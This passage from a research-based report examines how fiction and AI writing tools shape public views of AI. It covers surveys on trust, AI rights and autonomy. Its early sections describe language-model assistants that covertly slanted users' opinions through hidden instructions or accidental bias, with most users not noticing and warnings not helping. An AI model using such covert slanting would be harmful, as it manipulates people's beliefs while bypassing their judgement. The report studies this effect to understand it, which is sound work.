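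Green and Brock's fact-or-fiction labels did not change absorption. Appel's warning may have worked better because it gave viewers a motive to be suspicious of. It was also far more hostile than anything a publisher would print above a short story.

### Advocacy, propaganda, manipulation and accident

A story written to change minds need not be covert. Harriet Beecher Stowe published *Uncle Tom's Cabin* under her own name and made her opposition to slavery plain. Readers of such a novel may forget its purpose while they are absorbed in it, but they can recall it afterwards and decide whether they were manipulated.

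Propaganda is an organised effort to win public support for a cause. It can be open, like a government's recruitment poster, or covert, like a newspaper that a foreign government secretly funds. Manipulation roughly means bypassing someone's judgement instead of appealing to it. It can also be done openly, as when a relative makes someone feel guilty in front of the whole family at dinner. An anonymous pamphlet with sound arguments hides its source but doesn't manipulate its readers.

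Influence that nobody intended is a harder case. A language model might write sympathetic robots by default because its training text contained many of them, or because the people who rated its drafts preferred gentle endings. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of influence latent persuasion and notes that a model "may be opinionated by accident".

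Arguably, this is not persuasion. Persuading someone normally means trying to change their mind, and Friestad and Wright's model covers persuaders with goals and tactics. If a story is slanted by accident, a reader who thinks nobody is trying to persuade them is correct. Counting such stories as persuasion would also mean counting nearly all literature. Victorian novels, for example, are full of assumptions about marriage and class that their authors may never have examined.

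An unintended slant may still move readers' beliefs as far as a planned one, and persuasion knowledge is less useful as a defence because there is no motive to detect. The comparison with Victorian novelists also has limits, because their assumptions varied at least somewhat from one writer to another, whereas a few models could give the same slant to millions of stories. If a developer measures the slant and releases the model unchanged, it becomes hard to excuse the slant as accidental.

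Much of this dispute is about blame. The argument about AI-written fiction requires only that readers' beliefs shift without their noticing, so it makes sense to count an unnoticed slant as covert persuasion in a broad sense, even if nobody intended it. Intention matters more for remedies. A sponsor can disclose its aim, but a developer with no aim could disclose only the slant itself, and would have to measure it first.

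### Writing assistants with opinions

Experiments on AI writing assistants have tested whether people notice a slant that researchers deliberately put in a model's output. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction slanted the suggestions either for or against social media.

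People who wrote with the assistant expressed the view it favoured about twice as often as those who wrote alone. Laziness explains part of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest, but participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves. Their own views also moved toward the assistant's, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those without an assistant.

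Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced. Of those who disagreed with it, 30 per cent found them unbalanced, more than half called the assistant balanced and reasonable, and only about 20 per cent thought it had influenced their argument.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with Jakesch and others, involving 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with an assistant that favoured it. Attitudes among those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a 5-point scale, than among those who wrote unaided. They shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions.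 Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

The earlier study had not measured people's views beforehand, so the second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved toward the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not change. Most people again thought the assistant was balanced, and a majority completely disagreed that it had influenced them.

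This time the researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said the team was "very surprised", because similar warnings had helped against misinformation. Warnings might work only if they appear next to each slanted suggestion, an idea the team has raised but not yet tested. The researchers also didn't follow participants for long enough to learn whether their new opinions lasted.

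These results apply only partly to fiction. They are good evidence that a slant can influence people who don't notice it, and that telling them about it may not help. But the participants were writing, and people who have just argued for something may adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote, or infer their opinion from it, which readers of a finished story don't do. The weaker effect of the list suggests that writing mattered, so the findings apply most directly to people who write stories with a model.

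### Hard cases

OpenAI's 2025 story about AI and grief was very open about its source. Altman credited the model and also posted the prompt, according to a podcast from Project Narrative (2025). The story, reprinted in Zvi's *They Took MY Job?*, opens with the narrator admitting that it "comes with instructions". Its aim is less explicit. The critic Santiago Cortes, writing in ArtReview, argues that Altman "needs us to like him and his software", though most readers would expect a chief executive to promote a product. They might not expect that a story posted to demonstrate good prose could also make them more inclined to think of chatbots as capable of grief. The prompt contained no instruction to produce this effect, so if it happened, it was covert only in the broad sense that includes unintended effects.

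Suppose a group campaigning for AI rights pays someone to produce a web serial with a language model and posts it under an invented author's name. Readers do not know who is behind the serial or why, and may not suspect that it has a message. This is covert persuasion on any definition, and it would be equally covert if the group opposed AI rights. Labeling each chapter "AI-generated" would barely change that, because the group and its purpose would remain hidden. Some readers might even become less wary, assuming that a machine has no agenda. Naming the group would be much more useful, even if the label did not mention AI.

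By contrast, a reader who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story about a robot knows exactly what wrote it. If the robot escapes from its owner and everyone is delighted, the ending may reflect a tendency of the model, which the reader can't detect from one story. If the company had trained the model to favour such endings, the case would look much more like the campaign group's serial. If the reader had asked for a robot that deserves its freedom, the slant would be the reader's own and hardly covert, though the story might still strengthen the reader's view. An AI label would be useless in all these versions, because the reader already knows that an AI wrote the story.

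## How fiction about AI affects fear, trust and policy views

Most of the stories in the experiments described so far were about people's troubles, such as a stabbing, an illness or an unplanned pregnancy. A story about AI might have less influence, because readers may keep science fiction apart from what they know about the real world. *Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) describes research in which people used information from a fantastic story to answer real-world questions, but less often than information from a story in a familiar setting. A story about AI might also have more influence, because for decades most people met talking machines only in fiction. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that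 came to mind about AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films.

### Helpful robots in stories and films

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and seem eerie. He thought people would warm to them again only when the likeness was nearly perfect, and he called this dip in affinity the uncanny valley.

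Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, tested whether a story could make a humanlike robot less eerie. At a museum in Austria, 75 people interacted with Telenoid, a small robot built for long-distance conversation. Beforehand, some read a short story about the robot, some read a leaflet of facts about it, and the rest read nothing. In the story, Telenoid belongs to a "new interstellar time" and helps people on Earth maintain their relationships (quoted in part in EEJournal's *Giving a robot an origin story makes you more likely to trust*). According to OnFiction (2015), story readers found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the other two groups did.

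The difference between the story and the leaflet suggests that the story did more than supply information. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment may well have overestimated the effect. *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, by Mara, Appel and colleagues, reports that story readers also thought Telenoid more useful and were more willing to adopt it. The robot, the three introductions and the number of participants were the same, so this is probably the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

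A full-length film had a more mixed effect. Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length about a man who says he has built a time machine. The two films absorbed viewers about equally (5.18 and 5.21 on the 7-point scale). The students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people after the film and again online about 16 days later.

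People who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots might do. The difference was 1.00 point on a 5-point scale, or about 1.2 standard deviations, and it was still 0.97 after two weeks. Their willingness to use a care robot was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 later, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the true immediate effect could have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as films usually have.

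Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film indirectly raised willingness to use a care robot. Viewers with a clearer idea of care robots felt that the robots fitted their own lives and principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The estimated indirect effect was 0.30 points, with a range of uncertainty that excluded zero. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so the later links are correlations. The last link is also between two very similar questions, whether care robots fit a person's life and principles and whether that person would use one. The researchers also suggest that a clearer picture of a technology could put some people off it, which would offset part of any gain.

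Videos of real robots can raise hope and unease at the same time. In *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020), 160 people each watched one clip of either an advanced Boston Dynamics robot or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The company's doglike robot, Spot, left viewers more uncomfortable about robots than the Roomba did (4.64 against 3.13 on a 9-point scale) but also more hopeful about AI (5.49 against 4.85 on a 7-point scale). The advanced robots also made people more worried about losing jobs to AI. The clips weren't fiction, but the results suggest that researchers shouldn't treat fear and enthusiasm as opposite ends of one scale. A story might increase both, and a researcher who asked about only one would misjudge its effect.

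### Killer robots and other policy questions

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots" and borrow images from films. In Good Authority, where political scientists write for the public, Young and Carpenter explain that people had assumed such references shaped the debate, but nobody had really tested this. They ran a survey experiment, published in 2018, and summed up the answer as "Yes and no". People who watched more science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics. This finding is a correlation, because participants had chosen their own films before the survey.

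An experiment by Bingaman and others, described by Brewer and colleagues, varied both text and pictures. Participants read a description of AI as a means of social progress, a description of it as a Pandora's box, both, or neither. They also saw virtual assistants, household robots, menacing film characters such as Skynet (the military computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films), or no picture. Support for AI was highest when benign pictures accompanied the text about progress and lowest when film villains accompanied the text about danger. The pictures had no effect on their own. Pictures of film villains therefore seem to strengthen an argument against AI more than they replace one, though looking at a still image is very different from watching a whole film.

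Fiction can also change political views that its plot doesn't obviously address. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not lower their trust in politics. The stories weren't chosen for their portrayal of AI, but a story about machines taking over might affect both what people think of the machines and what they think citizens may justifiably do about a threat. A survey on AI policy would miss the second effect.

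### What science fiction viewers think of AI

Unlike experiments, surveys can cover years of ordinary viewing. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 about real and fictional AI. About 49 per cent were optimistic about AI's future and 20 per cent were pessimistic. When asked to tick everything AI can do, 19 per cent (228 people) ticked "take over the world". Those who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than other respondents.

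People's beliefs about AI were more closely related to whether they thought entertainment portrayed it realistically. Nader and colleagues report that those who did were "nearly 4 times more likely" to imagine having an affectionate relationship with an AI. This is an odds ratio, and the difference in shares was smaller. Leaving out neutral answers, the shares were 42 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic and 15 per cent of those who didn't. Those who found them realistic were also more optimistic about AI and less likely to say that it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance. They were slightly more likely to think it could take over the world (24 per cent against 19), but in groups of this size that gap could easily be chance.

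People who watch more science fiction also tend to be more supportive of technologies that don't yet exist. In a February 2024 survey, 1,015 American adults gave their views on uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Science fiction viewing was measured on a four-step scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for transforming planets, on a scale from 0 to 4. Films and series often portray mind uploading as horrifying. In one episode of the series *Black Mirror*, for example, a man keeps uploaded minds as captive servants. If these portrayals influence viewers, even a frightening story may make a technology more attractive by making it vivid.

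None of these results shows whether the viewing or the attitude came first. People who are already keen on new technology may choose to watch more science fiction, and a trait such as curiosity could lead to both. Judgments of a film's realism are even harder to interpret, because someone who already thinks AI could be a companion will naturally find a film about one more believable. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as age, education and politics.

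Brewer and colleagues obtained slightly better evidence by interviewing 1,205 of their participants again about six months later and measuring how their support for AI had changed. On average, the amount of science fiction people watched did not predict any change. People who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable by about 0.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with those who rarely did. Science fiction was related to change only in combination with other habits. The table shows the support that the researchers' statistical model predicted in autumn 2020 for people who had the same level of support in March.

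| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who kept up with technology news became more favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology became much less favourable. Brewer and colleagues had predicted the pattern for news, because coverage at the time was mostly positive. Of 114 news stories they examined, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. They had made no prediction about conversation, and suggest that menacing films may be more fun to talk about. That is plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. All the combinations together accounted for less than one per cent of the differences in people's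 later attitudes. Although the survey measured change, it can't rule out that some unmeasured interest led people both to watch science fiction and to change their minds.

### Whether wording is enough

Stories about AI usually give the machine thoughts, wishes and feelings. If anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or traits to something that isn't human, were enough to change opinion, almost any such story would do it, whatever its plot. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such language in non-fiction.

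Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the recommendation systems behind services such as Netflix. Half of the versions used anthropomorphic wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

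The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the competence of AI teachers. Carpenter had similarly found that support for a campaign to ban autonomous weapons was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or used neutral terms.

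This might mean that nobody changes their mind about AI in under an hour, so Hou and colleagues gave 97 other people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading this "Doomsday" material, people thought worse of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their views on who is responsible for harm and on whether AI will replace workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, even though this is a central theme of such warnings.

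The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks. Participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the change could come from the questions. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. The main comparison, between the two wordings, still holds because both groups of readers answered the same questions. The experiment covered only immediate effects, and the researchers note that human-sounding language might still matter if people encounter it for years.

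This suggests that in AI-written fiction, a narrator's use of "I think" or "I feel" will probably do little by itself to change readers' general views of AI. What the story implies about AI should matter more. But a few verbs in an explanatory article don't give readers a character to care about, so a fully developed AI character could still have an effect.

### From humanoid robots to chatbots

On this evidence, fiction can change how people feel about a particular robot and how clearly they can picture a new technology. The evidence is mixed on whether fiction changes willingness to use the technology, and mostly correlational on broad support or policy. Nothing suggests that science fiction simply makes people afraid of AI. The direction of the effect probably depends on the story. Both experiments with robot stories used friendly robots, and Appel and colleagues expected that stories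 in which technology punishes human arrogance might have the opposite effect. Their film study also provides the best evidence on duration, but the effect that lasted two weeks was a clearer idea of robots, not a change of attitude towards them.

These experiments may be a poor guide to how people now react to stories about chatbots. Telenoid was strange partly because of its body, which a chatbot doesn't have. Very few people in the 2010s had met a humanoid robot, so one story or film could supply much of what they knew. Appel and colleagues expected a weaker effect on people who already understood the technology. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare a story with hundreds of conversations. People with such experience may also view AI more favourably. In a University of Delaware survey released in 2020, 63 per cent of people who used voice assistants such as Siri supported developing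 AI, compared with 51 per cent of those who didn't, though supporters may have been more willing to try an assistant.

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 30 Hungarian students in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or technology. In the earlier interviews, science fiction was often the main source of students' ideas about AI's future. The later students relied on it less and talked more about their own use of AI, and about misinformation, jobs and fairness.

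Science fiction still had some influence, however. Across both rounds, 50 of the 60 students mentioned it without being prompted, and one said that *Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. More than half found a bad future easier to describe than a good one. They mentioned wars, machine dictators and specific films when describing bad futures, but often described good ones as little more than homes where robots washed the dishes. Most thought the films were wildly exaggerated and that anything like them was 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that fiction affects what people can imagine more than what they expect to happen. If so, attitude scales could miss part of its effect, and stories about a good future with AI might have more potential to influence people because there are so few of them.

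Everyday use of chatbots doesn't affect everyone's views in the same way either. Some of the later students thought their experience with chatbots showed how much the films had exaggerated. Others thought ChatGPT's fluency suggested the films had been partly right, and wondered what would come next. So the same story about a chatbot could seem far-fetched to one daily user and realistic to another.

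## How stories affect views on AI rights and AI autonomy

Most experiments on AI fiction have measured fear, trust or willingness to use a robot, which are poor guides to what someone thinks an AI deserves. A reader who finds the robot Telenoid less eerie after reading a story about it won't necessarily object to someone mistreating it. A reader who finds a fictional chatbot realistic may still think that real chatbots have no feelings and no claim to freedom.

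### Four separate attitudes

"Support for AI rights" can refer to any of four attitudes. People may believe that an AI is sentient, meaning that it can have positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. They may give AI moral consideration, meaning that they think an AI system's own interests or treatment matter. They may support legal rights for AI, which courts or governments would enforce. They may also accept AI autonomy, or freedom from human control.

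Each of these can exist without the others. Many people believe that pigs suffer but would not give them legal rights. Someone might think it wrong to torture a robot that feels nothing, because of what cruelty does to the torturer. The law protects dogs from cruelty, but their owners decide where they go. A trading program can buy and sell shares on its own without anybody thinking it has feelings or rights.

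The best evidence on how Americans combine these attitudes comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has run it five times since 2021. In the November 2026 wave, described in Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), only about 17 per cent of 1,344 adults thought that any current AI was sentient. But 64 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 85 per cent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Since 64 and 85 add up to 149, roughly half of the respondents or more must have wanted both respect and subservience. (The overlap is approximate because AIMS percentages usually leave out people with no opinion.)

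People also support some legal rights for AI more than others. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima and Kim, 2020), the study mentioned earlier in which short informational texts raised support, surveyed 1,270 people about 11 rights that future AI systems might have. Participants opposed most of the rights, including freedom of speech and the right to enter contracts, but favoured protection from cruel treatment. Protection from cruelty limits only what people may do, whereas a right to make contracts would let an AI act on its own behalf. Some opposition to "AI rights" may therefore be opposition to AI autonomy.

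A story can shift views on AI rights and AI autonomy in different directions. If a loyal household robot suffers under a brutal owner, readers may care more about how people treat robots but also believe more strongly that a good robot serves people. An experiment that measured only support for "AI rights" could miss both changes.

### American opinion from 2021 to 2026

Each AIMS wave used a new nationally representative sample of 1,099 to 1,344 adults. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each view in three of the five waves. The 2023 figures and the 2021 figures for legal rights and the ban come from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. The 2026 figure for legal rights comes from Gault's *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026).

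| View | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59 | 58 | 51 |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37 | 38 | 31 |
| Developing sentient AI should be banned | 58 | 62 | 69 |

With samples of this size, a difference of up to about 4 points between two waves could be chance, but the changes from 2021 to 2026 in the last four rows are all larger. Moral concern did not clearly fall between 2021 and 2023, so most of the decline probably came later. People became less generous towards sentient AIs, but belief that some AI is already sentient hardly changed.

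Support for a ban is hard to interpret because some people may fear sentient machines, while others may not want anyone to create beings that could suffer. Fear of AI has grown, though. Gault reports that more than 82 per cent of respondents in 2026 thought AI would harm humans, up from 69 per cent in 2021.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much the assumption of sentience matters. In 2023 the researchers put several statements to one sample with the word "sentient" and to another without it. With the word, 76 per cent agreed that torturing AIs is wrong and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them, compared with 61 and 27 per cent without it. The two samples answered different questionnaires, partly in different months, so other factors may also have contributed to these differences.

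Readers of fiction about a suffering robot also have to assume that the robot is sentient. The 2023 figures suggest that most readers would still oppose legal rights for AIs even if a story convinced all of them that real AIs are sentient. Such a story might do more to increase support for protecting AIs from harm. Adding "sentient" to the statement that it is wrong to physically damage an AI without its consent raised agreement from 46 to 65 per cent, the largest increase for any statement.

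### Exposure to AI stories and science fiction fans

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that exposure to "AI narratives", as rated by respondents, rose between 2021 and 2023, one of only nine reliable changes among the 93 tested. But the question covers how often people read or watch AI-related news, product descriptions, academic papers and blogs, as well as stories, films, television programmes and comics. ChatGPT appeared between the two survey waves, so news alone could explain the increase.

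People with more exposure tend to express more moral concern for AI, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which compared the representative 2024 sample with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. As a group, however, the Prolific users reported more exposure than the representative sample but less moral concern. The two groups must differ in other ways that matter more, but age, income, politics and experience of AI did not explain most of the gap.

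Many studies of attitudes to AI recruit participants on Prolific. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 57 per cent among Prolific participants and 66 per cent in the representative sample. A message or story that persuades Prolific users in an experiment might affect the general public differently.

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) analysed survey answers from 283 American Prolific users to find which traits and beliefs were associated with moral consideration of AI. One of the strongest predictors was how much people identified as science fiction fans, measured with statements such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan." The others were positive emotions towards AI, techno-animism (a sense that technology has something like a spirit or life force) and low substratism (prejudice against a mind because it runs on something other than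 biological material).

Each extra point of fan identity went with 0.38 points less moral exclusion of AI, which means denying that fairness applies to AI. Both were measured on 7-point scales. Fans also expected future AIs to have more of a mind, by 4.3 points out of 100 for each point of fan identity. These results control for age, politics and how often people used AI or saw media about it. Fans did not reliably extend moral concern to a wider range of people, animals and things, so they don't seem to be simply kinder than everyone else.

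Pauketat and Anthis suggest that science fiction might produce this pattern through narrative persuasion or identification with AI characters. As with science fiction viewing, people's views on AI could equally lead them to become fans. Fandom also involves more than reading, since fans belong to a group whose members may influence each other's views.

The survey also found a correlation of 0.43 between perceiving a mind in current AIs and supporting AI rights policies, so either one accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation between moral exclusion and support for these policies was −0.81, which corresponds to about 66 per cent. People who care more about how AI is treated therefore also tend to be more favourable to AI rights, although far more people support respect for AI than support rights for it. A story that made readers think current AIs have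 minds might have much less effect on either attitude.

### Experiments on sympathy for AI

For an experiment in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Groups*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis asked 273 Americans to imagine a future in which people scan human brains and run them as software called emulations. All the participants then read an article about an emulation created to work in a factory. It endures unpleasant conditions, suffers psychologically and is shut down when it becomes obsolete.

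Before reading, one group was told to imagine how the emulation felt, another was told to stay objective and detached, and a third received no instructions. Taking the emulation's perspective made no overall difference. On a 7-point scale, average moral concern for emulations was 3.95 in the perspective-taking group, 4.04 in the objective group and 4.05 in the group without instructions. Substratism scores did not differ reliably either.

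This result combines two opposing patterns. Readers who took the emulation's perspective felt more compassion for it and more connected to it than readers who stayed objective. Both feelings were associated with greater moral concern, a pattern the researchers call an indirect effect. But among readers with the same levels of compassion and connection, those who stayed objective showed more moral concern, which cancelled out the indirect effect. It is unclear why staying objective would help, but these readers may have thought more about whether the emulation was treated fairly. There was also no reliable indirect effect compared with readers who received no instructions, so telling people to take the AI's perspective may add little to what they already do.

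The experiment cannot show whether the article itself affected readers' moral concern, because all three groups read it. Testing this would require a group that read something unrelated.

Some evidence suggests that an AI can argue for its own rights as effectively as a person can. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* describes an experiment by Spence and colleagues, who showed 167 students a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights. Overall, 46 per cent said they would sign, and it made no difference who asked. However, a story might convey the same message without the explicit request that the robot made.

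A conjoint experiment can help show which kinds of AI character would win readers' sympathy. People choose between descriptions whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) gave 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of AIs each to find out which features make harming an AI seem more wrong. The table shows how many percentage points more often participants chose an AI when a feature was at its highest level than when it was at its lowest.

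| Feature | Increase in points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a human-like body | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
| Acts without human control | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals | 8 |

The AI's purpose mattered too. Participants chose AIs built for companionship about 10 points more often than those that worked for a business.

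These results match how popular fiction portrays sympathetic robots, which tend to be kind, emotional and roughly human in shape. But readers who love a fictional android may not feel the same way about a chatbot. In the 2023 AIMS survey, respondents showed less moral concern for "complex language algorithms" than for human-like companion robots (2.90 versus 3.34 on a 5-point scale).

Acting without human control raised moral concern only half as much as expressing emotions. This effect concerns an AI's ability to act independently, which is different from whether people would let it do so. But Ladak and colleagues describe earlier research in which people felt more uneasy about autonomous robots, partly because they saw the robots as a threat to jobs and human uniqueness. They suggest that people may give the highest moral consideration only to AIs with good intentions. If so, a story about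 a gentle, cooperative AI could increase sympathy for it without increasing support for its freedom. A story about an AI that acts on its own moral judgment could increase both, because the AI's good character is also a reason to let it decide for itself.

Participants in the conjoint experiment compared lists of features, so the results don't show how much a story would change anyone's views. Choosing one AI over another also doesn't mean that participants thought it wrong to harm either.

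Only one of these experiments used published fiction about robots. In *Regarding the Robot Perspective*, Warstat-Willms gave readers excerpts from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, which a robot narrates, and Jeanette Winterson's *The Stone Gods*. Some readers got versions told from the robot's perspective, while others saw the robot through the eyes of a human "bridge character". Warstat-Willms expected the robot's perspective to produce more empathy and the human's to produce more altruism, meaning willingness to help robots.

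The results leaned the opposite way on both measures. Readers felt more empathy when a human character described the robot and reported more altruism when the robot told its own story. But this pilot study had 32 people, with only 16 in the two main groups, so a few unusual readers could have produced either difference. Several comments also suggested that people simply preferred one of the two books. Even a reliable result would not have shown whether robot fiction increases altruism, because the study had no group that read about something else.

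### What fiction about animals suggests

Animals may be the nearest comparison to AI, since they too depend on people whose moral concern for them varies. The best-known example of a story influencing how people treat animals is Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty*, narrated by a mistreated working horse. In *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour*, Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022) credit the novel with prompting bans on many abusive practices. Historical cases like this are hard to evaluate because campaigners were often already working for the same reforms.

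Experiments by the literary scholar Wojciech Małecki and colleagues initially supported the idea. Readers of an excerpt from a Polish crime novel about an abused monkey showed more concern for animal welfare than readers of an unrelated excerpt from the same book. In a later experiment, the difference remained after a week but was gone after two months, and the story did not make people more willing to donate to an animal charity. A further experiment used an essay comparing the treatment of animals with that of African Americans. Neither the full essay nor a version containing only its story increased concern for animals, possibly because the Polish readers found it hard to identify with the narrator.

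Petterson and colleagues then ran a series of preregistered experiments in Britain. The table shows the fictional story's effect on concern for animal welfare, in standard deviations. The last figure is calculated from the published test result.

| Fiction compared with | Readers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a monkey, or a true story about one | 363 | Not significant |
| A magazine article about dark matter | 243 | 0.35 |
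| An unrelated true text (with a more violent story) | 184 | 0.01 |
| A true story about the same animal, a monkey or a lizard | 290 | 0.37 |

Chance could explain much of the apparent contradiction between these results. With 184 readers, an observed effect of 0.01 is compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.3. The comparison with the article about dark matter is also less reliable because the researchers recruited those readers later instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time. Combining the two comparisons with unrelated texts gives an average effect of about 0.2, a little below the usual effect of a story on attitudes in laboratory studies.

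Readers in the last experiment became more concerned about animals in general, whichever animal they had read about, and even about nature. This suggests that sympathy for one creature can spread to others. But fiction and non-fiction readers were equally willing to donate, and in the experiment with the violent story, fiction readers were less willing to donate than the others. A story might similarly make people say that AI deserves respect without leading them to sign a petition or change their vote.

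Animals are an imperfect comparison for AIs in several ways. Hardly anyone doubts that a monkey can suffer. Petterson and colleagues' readers rated monkeys' mental abilities close to 6 out of 7, even after reading only facts. Readers of a story about an AI, by contrast, often doubt that the character could exist at all. In their perspective-taking research, Ladak and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with an article about a farmed pig. Readers rated its believability at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for the article about the emulation.

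Animal fiction may also have had less room to change opinion, because average concern for animal welfare was already above 5 out of 7 among people who had read about something else. Moral concern for emulations was about 4. AI stories might therefore have larger effects than animal stories if readers can accept the premise.

Fear is probably the most important difference. Few people worry that well-treated monkeys will take over, so being kind to them seems to carry little risk. A story about AI can increase both sympathy and alarm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that growing attention to AI risk may make people less willing to consider AI's interests. They had found in 2021 that people who were more cautious about AI development were less concerned about future sentient AIs. Animal stories also usually promote better treatment, not freedom from human control, so they provide some evidence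 on moral consideration but almost none on AI autonomy.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to fiction for or against AI rights or AI autonomy and then measured their views on either. This applies to stories by both human authors and language models. Existing studies each cover part of the question. Lima and Kim randomly assigned texts and measured support for rights, but their texts were not fiction. Warstat-Willms used fiction but did not measure support for rights, and the experiments with animal stories measured concern for animals rather than AI.

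A direct test would not be difficult. One group could read a story in which an AI deserves its freedom, a second could read one in which freeing the AI is a mistake, and a third could read an unrelated story. About 400 readers per group would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Using several stories on each side would help show that the result did not depend on one plot.

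The experimenter would need to ask about each of the four attitudes separately. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) offers a useful template. In its first experiment, participants read matched sets of facts about an invented assistant called Corion, which was autonomous in one version but not the other. The researchers then measured how sentient Corion seemed, how people thought it should be treated, how threatened they felt by AI and whether they supported banning advanced AI. A test of fiction could replace the facts with stories and add questions about legal rights and freedom from human control.

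Until someone runs such a test, any effect of stories on views about AI rights has to be inferred from evidence on other subjects and other kinds of text. It would be surprising if stories influenced views on other subjects but not on AI rights. But the size of the effect is unknown, and there is even less basis for predicting how stories affect views on AI autonomy.

### Why the polls do not settle the question

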